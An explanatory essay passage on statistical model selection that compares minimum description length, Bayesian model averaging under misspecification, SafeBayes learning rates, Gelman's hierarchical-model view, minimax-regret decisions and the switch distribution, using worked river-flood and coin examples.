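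Suppose a town has a long record of river levels and three models of it. In the table, the number of bits each model needs to encode the record already includes a penalty for the model's flexibility (the Occam factor, in Bayesian terms).

| Model | Bits to state it | Bits for the record | Total | Probability | Chance of a flood within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 10 | 190 | 200 | 57% | 2% |
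| Steady rise | 13 | 188 | 201 | 29% | 10% |
| Accelerating rise | 16 | 186 | 202 | 14% | 30% |

The probabilities use the bits needed to state each model as its prior, so they are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. MDL selects the model with no trend, and relying on that model alone gives a 2 percent chance of a flood. Averaging the three forecasts, weighted by probability, gives (4 × 2 + 2 × 10 + 1 × 30) ÷ 7, or 8.3 percent. This is the best forecast from these figures, and it is about four times the simplest model's forecast, even though that model is the most probable of the three.

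Averaging also gives a shorter code, 199.2 bits here. By the mixture bound, the code built on the average can't be longer than the shortest total.

In a discussion on Andrew Gelman's blog, Radford Neal pointed out that an average of many complicated curves can be much simpler than a typical curve among them. A forecaster can therefore make smooth, cautious predictions without believing that the true curve is smooth. Grünwald agreed in the same discussion that averaging usually predicts better than choosing one model.

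A single model is still easier to explain and test than an average of several, and the choice between them matters less when one model has a wide lead. If the model with no trend led each rival by ten bits, the averaged forecast would be 2.04 percent.

### When every model on the list is wrong

An average of several models' forecasts can predict better than any one of them. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate models give heads a probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.1. Encoding the flips with the best of these, the 0.6 model, takes 1.03 bits per flip on average. The 0.9 and 0.1 models would each take 1.74 bits, but averaging their forecasts with equal weight on every flip gives 0.5, which takes exactly 1 bit.

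With three candidates this does no lasting harm, because Bayesian weights depend on how well each coin has predicted on its own. After 20 flips with ten heads, the 0.6 coin is about 18,000 times as probable as either of the others. The danger is greater in a family so large that new bad hypotheses keep replacing those the data have ruled out.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, produced this failure in linear regression. In their simulated data, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of four predictors, plus noise. Each candidate model used the first k predictors, with k ranging from 0 to 50, and assumed that the noise has the same spread for every data point.

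In one version of the experiment that assumption was true. In the other, a coin flip decided whether each data point was ordinary or "easy", meaning that every predictor and the outcome were exactly zero, with no noise. The ordinary points had twice the noise variance used in the first version, which kept the overall variance the same. The four-predictor model was the best candidate in both versions. It contained the true relationship between predictors and outcome, and in the second version it was wrong only about the noise.

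Bayesian averaging performed very well when the assumption about noise was true. When the data included the easy points, it gave most of its probability to models with far too many predictors, and its forecasts were inaccurate and overconfident. It recovered with enough data, but it needed much more when the list included models with up to 100 predictors. Grünwald and van Ommen infer, without proving it, that it would never recover with no upper limit on the number of predictors.

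The easy points caused the trouble even though they lay exactly on the right line. In a related test with 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, the true curve was flat, but standard Bayesian inference produced a wavy one. It did very well when given only the points that were not easy, about half the sample.

The average matched the true pattern of noise, narrow when every predictor is zero and wide elsewhere, which no single model did. When every predictor is zero, a linear model forecasts only its constant term, so the overfitted models nearly agree. Elsewhere they disagree, so their average is spread more widely. The average therefore gained many bits at the easy points, but its forecasts of the outcome at ordinary points were still poor.

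In one run, after about 90 points, the average had saved more than 40 bits compared with the best single hypothesis. If the models and priors had been right, the chance of this would have been less than one in ten trillion, so compression this good was a sign that something was wrong with the models.

The experiment was designed to be difficult, and AIC, BIC and cross-validation also performed very poorly on it. When the easy points had a little noise, the failure was smaller but did not disappear. Rianne de Heide found similar overfitting in real data on daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

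### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less influence. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power η, the learning rate, before applying Bayes' theorem:

new probability of a hypothesis ∝ prior probability × P(data | hypothesis)^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian inference, and with η = 0 the data don't change the prior. A lead of b bits in code length gives odds of 2^(ηb) instead of 2ᵇ. At η = 0.4, a ten-bit lead gives odds of 16 to 1 rather than 1,024 to 1.

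The right value of η depends on the unknown source of the data. Choosing it by Bayesian evidence fails because the same misleading average scores well on that measure, and the chosen value tends to be near 1. SafeBayes instead tries 25 values between 1 and 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected number of bits needed to encode the next point using one hypothesis drawn at random from the current probabilities. It then picks the value with the smallest total. A random draw predicts well only if most of the probability is on hypotheses that are good individually.

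SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard averaging when the models were right and far better when they were wrong. With the easy points, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

However, a lower learning rate doesn't add the missing model to the list. A researcher who noticed that the noise varied would do better to model the variation. Grünwald and van Ommen's *Supplementary material* also acknowledges that lowering the learning rate can't fix some problems with wrong models.

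### Gelman's case for complex models

Gelman thinks a preference for few parameters guards against overfitting mainly when researchers fit models by least squares or maximum likelihood, which find the best-fitting parameter values. He prefers hierarchical models, which treat the parameters as draws from a distribution and estimate that distribution from the data. His ideal model allows "everything to matter a little bit", with no effect set to zero.

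Gelman's example is a study with 100 possible predictors. One researcher keeps the five that look best, and another keeps all 100 but pulls their estimated effects towards zero. Suppose each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the expected total squared error in two cases. In the first, the true effects form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the second, five effects equal 10 and the rest are zero.

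| Method | 100 small effects | Five large effects |
|---|---|---|
| Use every estimate as it stands | 100 | 100 |
| Keep the five largest estimates and set the rest to zero | 46 | 5 |
| Multiply every estimate by the best common factor | 20 | 83 |

Gelman works mostly in social science and public health, where many small effects are plausible, and the table supports his view in that case. When a few effects are large, the simpler model does much better, although a prior with a few large effects and many near zero would remove most of its advantage.

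Grünwald replied on the blog that complex models still have to compress the data. He sees no conflict between MDL and models with very many parameters, as long as the prior makes the code built on the whole model short. The redundancy is the number of extra bits this code needs compared with the code built on the true source. Andrew Barron showed that the error of Bayesian forecasts, measured in bits per observation, shrinks roughly as the redundancy divided by the sample size. A redundancy of 50 bits over 1,000 observations is 0.05 bits each, and if the total stays at 50 bits, the error per observation becomes negligible as the data grow. If the redundancy grows in proportion to the data, the forecasts never converge to the truth.

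This seems the right way to settle the dispute. Gelman is right that counting parameters is a poor way to control overfitting, and Grünwald gives a test of whether a prior is controlling it. Gelman accepts that complex enough Bayesian models can overfit, and calls this one of the five most important open problems in statistics.

### Keeping several models until the decision

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the preference for simplicity itself. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments or hypotheses are more likely to be true. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to use simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit equally well, and Dominitz and Manski criticise him for not explaining why scientists must choose only one.

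Dominitz and Manski instead propose using every credible model to make the decision. The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and the available actions, then discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. To choose among the remaining actions without assigning probabilities to the states, Dominitz and Manski favour the minimax-regret rule. An action's regret in a given state is how much worse it does than the best action for that state. The rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

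In the river example, suppose a flood would cause $1 million of damage. A $30,000 low wall would halve the damage, and a $120,000 barrier would prevent all of it. The table shows expected costs in thousands of dollars.

| If the true model is | Do nothing | Low wall | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trend | 20 | 40 | 120 |
| Steady rise | 100 | 80 | 120 |
| Accelerating rise | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Largest regret | 180 | 60 | 100 |

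Doing nothing has a regret of 180 if the rise is accelerating, because it costs 300 and the barrier would have cost 120. The low wall has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule selects it. A more pessimistic rule, maximin, is based only on the worst cost of each action and selects the barrier.

A town that trusted only the simplest model would do nothing. If the town averages over the models using the probabilities in the earlier table, the low wall has the lowest expected cost, 71 against 83 for doing nothing. But those probabilities penalise each model for the bits needed to state it. If the town gave the three models equal prior probability, the accelerating rise would have a posterior probability of 76 percent, the chance of a flood would be 25 percent, and the barrier would have the lowest expected cost. The minimax-regret rule uses no probabilities, so the town wouldn't have to decide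 how much weight to give simplicity.

Dominitz and Manski see climate modelling as a case of this kind. There is only one climate history, several models fit it reasonably well, and the simplest need not be the most credible. In 2021, Manski and two colleagues proposed combining the leading climate models with the minimax-regret rule.

The best reply is that the rule, used this way, also ignores evidence. If the river record alone favoured the no-trend model by 20 bits over each rival, the best choice under averaging would be to do nothing, but under the rule it would still be the wall. The rule's result also depends on which models are listed. Adding a fourth model with a 60 percent chance of a flood would change the choice to the barrier, however badly that model fitted the record.

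Dominitz and Manski accept that the choice can change a lot with the list of models, and want the list to contain only realistic possibilities. But deciding when a model is too improbable to include requires some measure of how well the data support it, and code lengths provide one. Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory, which they recommend elsewhere, does use the data, by comparing whole procedures for turning samples into actions.

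Their objection also does not apply to simplicity as a method, including Sterkenburg's defence of it, which they quote. Someone with a decision to make can check it by repeating the calculation without the bits for stating the models. If the best action changes, as it does for the town, the decision depends on a preference for simplicity that does not come from the data.

### Larger models for larger samples

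Gelman and Grünwald agree that models should become richer as data accumulate. Neal objected to Grünwald's advice to prefer simple models for small samples, because a prior belief about the world shouldn't depend on how much data someone collects. Grünwald replied that he doesn't change the prior. Even with the prior fixed, the selected model becomes richer as data accumulate, just as MDL kept the fair coin after 1,000 flips with 53 percent heads but would drop it after 10,000 flips with the same percentage.

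Grünwald and Roos add that a researcher can give a simple model a large weight without believing in it. The researcher may hope that the simple model will already predict reasonably well, while being almost certain that a larger one will eventually do better. Grünwald and Roos call such weights a luckiness function, because the researcher learns quickly if the data happen to suit the weights.

For forecasting, however, choosing models by total code length can mean switching to the complex model too late. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) call this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*. Suppose a simple model is 30 bits ahead after 100 observations, and a complex model then saves 0.1 bits on each new one. The totals become equal only after 400 observations, so anyone who follows them uses the worse forecaster for 300 observations. The same thing happened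 with the wave curves of Lotfi and colleagues.

Van Erven and colleagues' solution, the switch distribution, averages over strategies that use the simple model up to some point and the complex one afterwards. In one version, the strategy that changes at observation i has weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Changing at observation 101 then adds 13.3 bits to the code length, but after 400 observations the total is still 16.7 bits shorter than with either model throughout.

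The switch distribution also comes close to combining the advantages of BIC and AIC. When the true distribution is in one of a finite number of models, BIC eventually selects the smallest model that contains it, but AIC's forecasts improve faster. Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no method can fully combine the two advantages. The switch distribution eventually selects the smallest true model, and its forecasts fall behind the best possible rate only by a factor of order log log n, where n is the number of observations. Log log n rises from 1.9 to 2.6 as n grows from a thousand to a million.
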